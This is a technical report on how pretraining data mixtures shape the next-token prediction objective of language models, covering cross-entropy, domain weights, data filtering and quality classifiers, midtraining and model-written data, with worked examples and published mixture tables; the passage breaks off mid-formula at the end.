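# Pretraining data mixtures and whether next-token prediction is a single objective

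## What does next-token training minimise, and where do the data weights enter?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. In the first stage of building one, pretraining, developers run the program over a large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives more probability to the words that actually follow. They measure progress with a single number, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. The average covers many kinds of writing, and developers have to decide how much each kind counts. Pretraining and these decisions are the subject here. Later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, use other objectives.

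Whether the average amounts to one objective matters for an argument about the risks of AI. The argument is that natural selection optimised humans for one simple thing, inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on genes, counting the copies that relatives pass on), but humans came to want other things, and AI training may go the same way. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrated this on the podcast Clearer Thinking: a liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but once people had the technology, it led them to Oreos and Doritos. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also compares AI companies to evolution, but it places next-token prediction one level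 further in, as the counterpart of the human brain learning to predict its own senses. If pretraining has no single target, the comparison with evolution may need restating.

### From tokens to cross-entropy

Models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. At each point in the text, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 entries. After "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), a model could give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The model's loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the real text. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats,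 a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61.

Here is the whole calculation for the sentence "The food was delicious.", with invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | food | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The food | was | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The food was | delicious | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The food was delicious | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

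The losses add up to 8.29, and their average, 2.07 nats per token, is the model's next-token cross-entropy on this sentence. The product of the four probabilities is 1/4,000, and its negative logarithm is also 8.29. So a low cross-entropy means the model assigned a high probability to the text as a whole.

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages to estimate how predictable English is. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, remark that developers now train language models essentially on performance at this game. They call minus the log probability of the next token a code length, because it is also the length of the code needed to record that token using the model's predictions. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*,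 ran a 70-billion-parameter model over 925 short stories from Reddit and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token. A model that gave every token a probability of about 1 in 13 would have the same loss.

### Entropy and divergence

No model reaches zero loss, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that after "The food was" people write "delicious" half the time, "expensive" 30% of the time and "bland" 20% of the time, and that a model gives these words probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Its average loss on what people write is 1.26 nats. A model with exactly the right probabilities would still lose 1.03 nats, because the next word varies. The other 0.23 nats of the first model's loss come from its wrong probabilities.

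The same split holds in general. Write p for the probabilities with which the text continues and q for the model's. Then, summing over all possible next tokens,

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The left side is the expected cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) also calls excess entropy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Training can therefore lower the cross-entropy only by lowering the divergence, and the best possible predictor reproduces the text's own probabilities.

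Because a long passage occurs only once, with one continuation, researchers can't measure the two terms separately in practice. They have to estimate how much of the loss on the next word was unavoidable. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the entropy of 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, at roughly 0.71 bits per byte (a bit is 0.69 nats). On the same passages, small models that differed only in the random seed of their training diverged from one another by about 0.1 bits per byte.

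The entropy of English also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor may use and on the kind of text. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* that more context can never raise the entropy, and Scheibner and colleagues found that models' losses on web text were still falling at about 10,000 characters of context. Zhong and colleagues measured lower losses on children's stories than on general fiction, and the highest on modern poetry. Scheibner and colleagues also found poems harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, though they leave open whether the poems or the models' training data account for the gap. The text surely explains some of the difference, since children's stories use a smaller vocabulary and simpler plots. The same model's average loss therefore changes with the choice of text.

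### Domains and their weights

Developers sort their training text into domains, which are named parts such as code, encyclopedia articles or forum posts. Let there be k of them, and let L_i be the model's cross-entropy on domain i. During training, as Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, set it out, each piece of text comes from domain i with probability h_i, and these mixture weights add up to one. The expected loss on the next piece is then the chance that it comes from the first domain times the average loss there, plus the same product for each of the others:

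L_h = h_1 L_1 + h_2 L_2 + … + h_k L_k

Pretraining minimises this quantity. The shares count tokens, so a long document weighs more than a short one. The weights are multipliers, so if h_1 is zero, the model's predictions on the first domain do not affect the quantity.

Suppose we compare two models on two domains, code and forum posts. Model A has a loss of 1.0 nats per token on code and 3.0 on forum posts. Model B is worse on code, at 1.3, and better on forum posts, at 2.9.

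| Share of code | Share of forum posts | Average loss of model A | Average loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.60 | 2.58 |
| 33% | 67% | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.10 |

Training judges a model only by its average loss, and by that standard B is better when code makes up one-fifth of the mixture and A is better when it makes up one-third. The order changes at one-quarter. Both models are the same in every row, yet A's average loss falls from 2.60 to 2.00 as the share of code rises, because code is easier to predict than forum posts. A lower training loss on a new mixture therefore doesn't prove that the model is better.

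A developer can give a domain more weight by drawing from it more often or by multiplying its losses. *DataFlex* (2026) treats these as separate operations. It calls the first data mixture, applied when the training program picks its text, and the second data reweighting, applied when the program computes the correction to the model. Both have the same effect on the loss over the full data. Suppose the data is 200 code files and 800 forum posts of equal length, and model A's loss is 1.0 on code and 3.0 on forum posts. The average loss is (200 × 1.0 + 800 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 2.60. Copying every code file once changes it to (400 × 1.0 + 800 × 3.0) / 1,200 = 2.33. Code's share rises from a fifth to a third, rather than to two-fifths, because the copies also increase the total number of documents. Counting each code loss twice, without making copies, gives the same total loss of 2,800 and the same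 total weight of 1,200. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any set of sampling rates there are loss weights that give the identical loss over the full data.

Training, however, computes the loss on small random batches rather than the full data and updates the model after each batch, which makes the two methods behave differently. Suppose a domain supplies 1% of the text and the developer wants it to count for 10%. Sampling draws one document in ten from that domain and gives it ordinary weight. Loss weighting still draws only one in a hundred but multiplies its loss by about ten, so the domain's updates are less frequent and larger. The same study trained translation models on a large English–Czech and a small English–Romanian collection and found a variance between batches of 0.62 with extra sampling and 2.25 with loss weights. Extra sampling learned faster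 but overfitted the small collection more readily. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out text.

Pretraining runs stop long before such differences are certain to disappear. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general-knowledge text to one part mathematics. Doubling the loss weight of the mathematics, on the same stream of text, raised the score on a test of school mathematics problems from 27.67 to 38.59 and the score on a broad knowledge test slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. In the objective, a seven-to-one mixture with the mathematics counted double is equivalent to a seven-to-two mixture. Yet over much of the range, varying the loss weights at fixed proportions produced better combinations of the two scores than changing the mixture directly. Sampling frequency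 and loss weight are therefore separate controls over a finite training run, even though the objective contains only their product.

The mixture weights are also distinct from the developer's goals for the finished model. A developer who cares only about mathematics, for example, might still train mostly on web pages. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, use a separate set of weights for how much each domain matters to the finished model's performance. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, train on one mixture and evaluate the model on other collections of text.

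### Form and content

The training loss depends on two things, which this report calls its form and its content. Arguments about "the" objective of pretraining often conflate them. The form is the rule that sets the penalty for each prediction, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Statisticians call this rule the log score. The content is the body of text over which training averages the penalty, including its domains and their weights.

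The loss has a simple, exact form, and its use of the logarithm is less arbitrary than it looks. A scoring rule is proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes this property as "honesty is the best policy". A rule is local if the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof that any rule with both properties is equivalent to the log score.

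But the ideal prediction would be the same under another proper rule, such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome. In the restaurant example, the model that predicts 80%, 10% and 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.76, while a model that predicts the correct 50%, 30% and 20% has 0.62, the lowest possible. The path of training would differ, because the log score penalises a confident mistake much more heavily.

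With the log score held fixed, changing the data mixture can change the best prediction. Suppose the word "import" opens code files and news stories equally often, and "numpy", the name of a software library, follows it in 60% of the code files and none of the news stories. The best predicted probability of "numpy" after "import" is 12% if code makes up a fifth of the mixture and 30% if it makes up half. Belenki and colleagues prove that, in general, the ideal predictor for a mixture is a weighted combination of the ideal predictors for its domains.

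It is still reasonable to speak of one objective. A weighted mixture of domains is a valid probability distribution, as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out, so once the developer has fixed the weights there is one distribution, one rule and one number to minimise. But the mathematics does not determine the weights. Someone has to choose k − 1 numbers for k domains and decide where one domain ends and the next begins. "Exact and simple" describes the log score well, but whether it also describes the distribution over which the score is averaged depends on the text that developers collect and the shares they give it.

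## What mixtures do developers use, and how do they set them?

Developers rarely train on text in the proportions in which they find it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI stated that it had deliberately not weighted GPT-3's sources in proportion to their size. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The mixture also included WebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Books1 and Books2, two collections of books whose origin OpenAI did not identify.

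| Source | Unique tokens (billions) | Share of available text | Share of training | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

An epoch is one full pass through a domain's unique text. Training went over each Wikipedia article about three times and never reached more than half of the Common Crawl text. The number of epochs follows from the weight:

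epochs for domain i = h_i × D / U_i

The number of epochs a domain gets is its weight times the number of tokens in the whole run, divided by the number of unique tokens in the domain. GPT-3's run had 300 billion tokens, and Common Crawl had 410 billion tokens and a weight of 60%, so training went through it 0.60 × 300 / 410 = 0.44 times. For WebText2 the formula gives 3.5 epochs, more than the published 2.9. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, a domain with a weight of 2% supplies 300 billion tokens, so if it has only 50 billion unique tokens, training goes through it six times. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses the same rule to work out how many copies of a small dataset to shuffle into web text.

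For a few years other developers published similar figures. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives Wikipedia a weight of 4.8% and 3.2 epochs. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) reports training on 1.4 trillion tokens, using most of the text once and Wikipedia and books about twice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish no mixture for their leading models. In 2024 *DataComp-LM*, a study of how to choose training text, noted that such details were becoming rare even for models whose parameters anyone can download, and listed Llama, Mistral and Gemma among those without public training sets. The most detailed recent descriptions come from open projects with smaller budgets, and the leading developers may weight their text quite differently.

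The division of labour inside companies may also matter. Raffel (2025) suggests in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* that semi-isolated teams build many of the leading models, with one team choosing the architecture and objective and another preparing the pretraining data. If so, different people often choose the loss formula and the text it averages over.

### From web crawl to data pool

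The main open example is Olmo 3, a pair of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how many web documents remained after each step of preparation.

| Step | Documents left (billions) | What loses weight |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction from 104 crawls | 252.6 | Page markup |
| Rule-based filters | 38.7 | Very short and very long pages, spam, pages full of symbols or repetition, other languages |
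| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | Pages that occur many times |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 | Pages that differ only in details such as headers |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | Boilerplate inside pages, 14% of the remaining text |

The rules about length alone removed 103 billion documents, two-fifths of the collection, while a blocklist of web addresses removed less than 1%. A document that fails a filter gets a weight of zero. The collection shrank from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, so each remaining document's share is 6.5 times as large as before.

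Deduplication also changes the weights. If 200 websites carry the same press release, it appears 200 times in the raw crawl but only once after deduplication. Among near copies, Ai2 keeps the most recent. Ai2 accepts that deduplication loses some information about quality, because pages that many sites copy tend to be slightly better than average. By the end of this stage, fewer than 4% of the original documents remain. Ai2 later repeats some pages, but chooses them by a quality score rather than by how often other sites copied them.

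Ai2 then runs a classifier that assigns each page to one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, so that it can weight the topics separately. On 20,000 test pages, the classifier agreed with the reference labels 76% of the time. It found 90% of the pages about food but only 57% of those about history and geography. A weight for history and geography therefore misses many pages on those subjects, because it applies only to pages the classifier labels that way.

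Ai2 processed academic PDFs separately. It collected 238 million of them and removed spam, duplicates, non-English documents, documents whose text it could not extract, and documents with more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. It also removed documents, such as bank statements, that contain personal information and were never meant to be public. About 108 million PDFs remained.

### Quality classifiers

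Developers can use rules to catch spam and broken pages, but to favour good writing, they train a small classifier on examples of text they want and examples of ordinary web text. A high score means that a page resembles the text they want, so their choice of examples determines what counts as "quality".

DCLM-Baseline, a web collection from the DataComp-LM project, took its good examples from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of model-written material for training assistants, and from questions and answers on ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Ai2 used both sources for Olmo 3 and added two collections of chatbot conversations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb-Edu in 2024 by having a Llama model grade a sample of web pages for educational value, training a classifier to imitate the grades, and dropping pages that scored below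 a threshold. All three projects used language model output to help decide which human writing counts as good.

Developers then have to turn the score into a sampling rate. The simplest way is a cut-off. DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10% of a filtered and deduplicated web collection, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, so a page at the 91st percentile counts in full and a page at the 89th does not count at all. Ai2 used a rising curve for Olmo 3. It ranks the pages within each topic by quality, discards the bottom 40%, and sets the number of times that training uses the rest:

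f(x) = C (x − 0.4)^p e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x of at least 0.4

Here x is the page's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For each topic, Ai2 solves for C, p and λ so that the average of f yields the number of tokens the topic should supply and no quality band appears more than seven times.

Olmo 3's web text supplies an average of 0.55 tokens for every token in the pool. For a topic with that average, the simplest curve of this kind, a straight line (p = 1, λ = 0), gives a rate of 0.08 to the lowest band kept, from the 40th to the 45th percentile, and 1.76 to the top 5%. A page in the top band therefore counts 23 times as much as a page in the lowest band kept.

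Ai2 compared its curve with cut-offs at the top 50%, 30%, 10% and 5%, using models with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The curve gave the lowest loss on correct answers in all three groups of tests. On code, its loss was 0.72 bits per byte, against 0.88 for the best cut-off. The comparison covers only small models, but the gap is large for a change that doesn't alter the pool of data.

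A classifier of this kind can also give some groups of people's writing more weight than others', if those groups write more like the chosen examples. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this with a copy of GPT-3's filter, which they rebuilt from OpenAI's published description. The copy separates Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random Common Crawl pages, and it classified 92% of held-out documents correctly. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could link to census data by ZIP code.

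Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local home values, each 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree, or each 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style made a bigger difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

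The scores also did not match other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

The study covered only newspapers that were written by students and used one website template, and it tested a replica of the filter. It measured scores, not the behaviour of a model trained on the text that passed. The paper does cite a 2021 study by Gao, which found that aggressive use of the same kind of filter made models worse at later tasks. The student newspaper scores do not apply to DCLM or Olmo 3, whose classifiers learned from different examples. People who write like a helpful chatbot or a patient Reddit user are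 also a particular group, but finding out who they are would take a new measurement.

### Weights and repetition

Ai2 sorted and scored a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, then drew a training mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from it. The last column below shows the tokens in the mixture divided by the tokens in the pool.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of training | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
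| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Code's share of the mixture is almost five times its share of the available data, and for mathematical web pages the ratio is seven. The weight of individual web pages varies widely around the average, since Ai2 discards the worst pages and may repeat the best ones up to seven times.

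Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training mixture and makes up 0.04% of Olmo 3's. In a run of 5.9 trillion tokens, a 3% weight would be 178 billion tokens. Wikipedia and Wikibooks provide only 3.7 billion unique tokens, so training would have to go through them 48 times. Ai2 avoids repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, because the benefit of further repetition falls quickly. Seven passes would have allowed a weight of 0.44%. As runs grow, this limit reduces the weight of any small source, however good, unless the source grows too. But Olmo 3's 0.04% is well below 0.44%, so the limit explains only part of the fall.

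*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys several rules that developers use to set weights. Proportional sampling weights each domain by its size, so every domain gets the same number of epochs. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight. Temperature sampling falls between the two. It raises each domain's original share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two domains have 90% and 10% of the text, T = 2 gives them 75% and 25%, and T = 3.33, the value used for the multilingual model mT5, gives them 66% and 34%. UniMax makes the weights as equal as possible while limiting how many times text is repeated. Chen and colleagues describe such rules as the usual starting point because they take almost no compute and work reasonably well.

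Ai2 instead computed most of Olmo 3's weights from the results of many very small models trained on different mixtures. But its pool of web data was not ready when the work began, so Ai2 computed the topic weights on DCLM-Baseline and expected them to carry over to its own pool.

*Nemotron-CC* (2024), from Nvidia, tested its data in a blend of 73% English web pages, close to Olmo 3's web share, and 27% code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia. For the larger of its earlier OLMo 2 models, Ai2 repeated the mixture as a whole. *OLMo-Detect* reports that the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models went through 4 trillion tokens once, the 13-billion model 1.2 times and the 32-billion model 1.5 times. Repeating the whole mixture doesn't change the domain weights, because D and every domain's epochs rise by the same factor.

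### Midtraining

Many developers change the mixture near the end of pretraining. In this stage, called midtraining, they keep the same loss but use less text and select it more carefully, usually while reducing the size of the model's updates towards zero. Olmo 3's midtraining uses 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as its main stage.

| Kind of text | Main stage | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
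| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| LaTeX papers and encyclopedias | 0.9% | none |
| Questions and answers | none | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | none | 8.3% |
| Instructions and responses | none | 6.1% |

The formula for the loss is the same in both columns. Only the weights change, with some domains going to zero and others appearing for the first time. Developers can also teach a new skill, such as filling gaps, without changing the formula. Ai2 splits half of the documents from one code source into a beginning, a middle and an end, and trains the model to predict the concealed middle, still using the log score to set the penalty.

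Including midtraining in the average lowers the web share of Olmo 3's training only from 76.1% to 75.2%. Yet when Ai2 gave a partly trained model 10 billion more tokens, half from a synthetic mathematics collection and half from the web, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose by 38 points. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the data, because Ai2 had generated the collection to raise GSM8K scores. Ai2 also compared the result with the model before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from the smaller updates at the end. Still, such a large gain from so few tokens means that the weights late in a run have an effect far out of proportion to their share of the total. A full description of the objective therefore has to include the order of the mixtures as well as their weights.

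*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives a second recipe for this stage, used for Comma, a model trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text. Comma's final stage has 37.7 billion tokens. A 260-gigabyte code collection supplies 17% of them and a 12-gigabyte collection of open-access books supplies 16%, because the developers use only a tenth of the code but use the books twice.

In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) write that developers usually set midtraining shares by how much data they have. Olmo 3's recipe partly fits that description. Ai2 tested 25 mathematical sources in more than 80 short training runs, but it then used all or nearly all of the data from several it selected, so their weights reflect their size. Other sources have round token counts, such as 10 billion for each of two code sets and 5 billion for each of two sets of questions and instructions, which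 suggests that people picked the amounts by hand.

The amount of data available of each kind may be a poor guide to how much of it to use. Xu and Zheng trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30 different allocations of five kinds of logic puzzle, and the model did best on each kind when that kind had a moderate share of 10% to 40%. The experiment was small and used artificial puzzles, and a larger share for one kind always meant less for the others, so the exact range may not apply elsewhere.

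### Model-written text

None of GPT-3's five sources was a collection of model-written text, and Ai2 describes the main-stage data for Olmo 3 as natural. But in Olmo 3's midtraining, the sources that Ai2 labels as synthetic supply 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens. These synthetic tokens are about 1% of the two stages together, but they come in the part of the run where each token has the most effect on the model.

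Most of this text starts from something that people wrote. Ai2 had the model Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages, and had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit threads on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions. It also generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics test, together with solutions in code and conversations about them. Finally, it had a model write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia questions restore some of the weight that encyclopedic text had lost, since they supply 3.0 billion tokens in midtraining, compared with 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the main stage.

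Licences also affect the mixture. Some of the best synthetic collections were generated with Llama models, and under Meta's licence any model trained on them would need "Llama" in its name. Ai2 made its own versions with Qwen models instead. In short test runs, its mathematics collection did slightly better than the original, but its code collection raised scores less per token.

Rewriting does not always improve text. *Nemotron-CC* describes several kinds of rewriting, including summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs. Ai2 tested the Nemotron collections for Olmo 3 and found that the question-and-answer pairs helped but the other kinds were worse than natural text, so it left those out.

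The synthetic label covers only text that developers generated or collected on purpose. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so some of them must be model-written too. Those model-written pages count as natural text in the mixture table, and their share is unknown.

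## When do the weights change what a model learns?

How much the weights matter depends on the limits of the learner. The simplest case is a model of unlimited size that trains on unlimited text from every domain. Belenki and colleagues, who proved that the ideal predictor for a mixture blends the ideal predictors for its domains, also worked out the proportions of the blend. Let x be the text so far, called the prefix, and let P_i(x) be the probability of that prefix in domain i. Then

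share of domain i in the blend = h_i P_i(x) / (h_1 P_1(x) + … + h_k P_k(x))

This is Bayes' rule. The share equals the probability that a text from the mixture belongs to domain i, given how it begins.

Suppose a prefix has a probability of 0.01 in the first domain and 0.001 in the second. The ideal predictor for the first domain gives a particular next token a probability of 0.9, and the ideal predictor for the second gives it 0.2. With equal mixture weights, the first predictor has a 0.91 share of the blend, and the blended probability of the token is 0.84. With weights of 10% and 90%, the first predictor's share falls to 0.53 and the blended probability to 0.57. The two shares are then almost equal because the second domain supplies nine times as much text, but the prefix is ten times as common in the first.

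If a prefix occurs in only one domain, the weights cancel, and that domain's predictor has a share of 1 whether its weight is 1% or 99%. The blend shares equal the mixture weights when a prefix is equally common in every domain, like "import" in the earlier example. Longer prefixes are usually close to the first case. After ten lines of Python, the text is almost certainly not a news story, so the weights of code and news barely affect the ideal prediction.

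Belenki and colleagues also tried a cruder blend, which uses the mixture weights as shares whatever the prefix. They trained a separate 280-million-parameter model on each of seven domains, blended the seven models' predictions, and compared the result with models trained on 48 mixtures. The crude blend ranked the mixtures in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.91), but it predicted their average loss on the seven domains less accurately than guessing the same average figure for every mixture. Ignoring the prefix is a likely reason. In the example with weights of 10% and 90%, the crude blend would give the next token a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.57.

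### The cost of a small weight

The same reasoning limits how much an ideal learner can lose when a domain has a small weight. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, prove that if the sources do not differ in their inputs, the best model for a mixture is the mixture of the best models, with the mixture weights as shares. This covers the probability of a whole document, because at its start there is no prefix to differ. The ideal predictor therefore gives a document the probability

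P_h(document) = h_1 P_1(document) + … + h_k P_k(document)

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least h_i P_i(document). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

loss of the ideal predictor for the mixture ≤ loss of the ideal predictor for domain i − ln h_i

Both losses are totals for the document. A predictor for the whole mixture therefore loses at most −ln h_i nats more per document than a specialist in domain i. For a weight of 1%, that is 4.6 nats, or 0.0046 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. Most of the extra loss comes at the start, before the domain is clear, so it matters more for short texts. In a 20-token text, it could be as much as 0.23 nats per token. Doubling a domain's weight can reduce the loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per document. The bound fails only when the weight is zero.

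For an unlimited learner, then, doing well on one domain hardly reduces performance on the others, and different weights would produce nearly the same model. With seven domains, the ideal predictor for equal weights has a loss at most ln 7, or about 1.9 nats, per document higher than a specialist's on that specialist's domain. The same bound therefore holds against the best predictor for any other mixture of these domains.

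Real models behave quite differently. Belenki and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from their seven domains, once with equal weights and once with weights in proportion to the size of each domain. Their results, converted to nats per token, were:

| Domain | Equal weights | Weights by size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.67 | 2.53 | −0.14 |
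| C4 (filtered web pages) | 2.87 | 2.75 | −0.11 |
| Books | 2.69 | 2.73 | +0.03 |
| arXiv papers | 1.59 | 1.69 | +0.10 |
| GitHub code | 0.95 | 1.06 | +0.11 |
| Stack Exchange | 1.67 | 1.81 | +0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 2.18 | 2.37 | +0.18 |

Weighting by size improved predictions for web pages and worsened them for every other source. The gap for Wikipedia was 0.18 nats per token. On passages of about 1,000 tokens, the length tested, even a weight of 1% could raise an ideal learner's loss by at most one-fortieth of that gap. Almost all of the effect must therefore arise because real models have a finite size and train on a finite amount of text.

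### Limited size

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a simple account of what a model of limited size fails to learn. They treat knowledge as a list of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or adding two numbers, and assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it. They call these units quanta. Some are useful far more often than others, and the model assumes that the frequency of the kth most common skill follows a power law:

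p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model learns the most useful skills first, because they reduce the loss most. Suppose it has room for n skills, and every missing skill adds the same loss each time the text requires it. The avoidable part of the loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of the missing skills, which is roughly proportional to n^−α.

This would explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by training networks on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of 100 binary digits was odd or even. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. As the researchers increased the network width or the amount of training data, the networks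 learned more tasks, each abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Natural text fits the account less well. When Michaud and colleagues compared language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than at only one. If discrete skills exist, predicting a typical token must require several of them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the account predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. The list of skills is best treated as a simplification with testable predictions, rather than as an inventory of what is inside a network.

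*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) extends this account to several domains. Dai and Zheng assume that all domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, and that each domain also has rarer skills of its own. A model with room for N skills learns the shared ones, and the domains then compete for the remaining room. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition.

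If the model covers the x_i most common skills of domain i, the avoidable loss on that domain is c_i x_i^−b_i. Here c_i is the cost of a missing skill, and b_i reflects how quickly the domain's skills become rare. Dai and Zheng assume that training finds the allocation of room that minimises the weighted loss:

h_1 c_1 x_1^−b_1 + … + h_k c_k x_k^−b_k

Suppose a model has room for 30 skills across two domains with b = c = 1, ignoring the shared skills. Training then minimises h_1/x_1 + h_2/x_2, where x_1 + x_2 = 30. The best allocation makes x_1 and x_2 proportional to the square roots of the weights h_1 and h_2.

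| Weights of domains 1 and 2 | Skills learned | Loss on domain 1 | Loss on domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 15 and 15 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 80% and 20% | 20 and 10 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 90% and 10% | 22.5 and 7.5 | 0.044 | 0.133 |

A domain with four times the weight of the other gets only twice as much of the model's capacity, because each additional skill in a domain is rarer than the last. Changing the weights lowers the loss on one domain and raises it on the other, so no single model is best for every mixture.

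A domain's loss can change even when its own weight does not. Suppose there are three domains of this kind and the first always has a weight of 50%. If the other two have 25% each, the model learns 12.4 skills from the first domain, and its loss there is 0.080. If one of the other two has the whole 50%, the model learns 15 skills from the first domain and the loss falls to 0.067. The difference arises because two domains, each with its own common skills, take up more of the model's capacity than one domain with the same total weight.

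### Limited text

If capacity were the only limit, developers should always train on domains in proportion to how much they care about each one. Suppose these proportions, called the target weights, are 80% and 20%. Training on the same weights gives a target loss of 0.8 × 0.050 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.060, compared with 0.067 for equal weights and 0.062 for 90% and 10%. No mixture can beat 0.060, because when the training weights equal the target weights, the training loss and the target loss are the same, and training allocates capacity to minimise it. The argument holds for any number of domains.

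In practice, as Dai and Zheng note, the best training mixture is often far from the target. They attribute the difference to noise. A model that has seen a skill only a few times learns it imprecisely, even if it has room for the skill. Their full formula for the loss on domain i is

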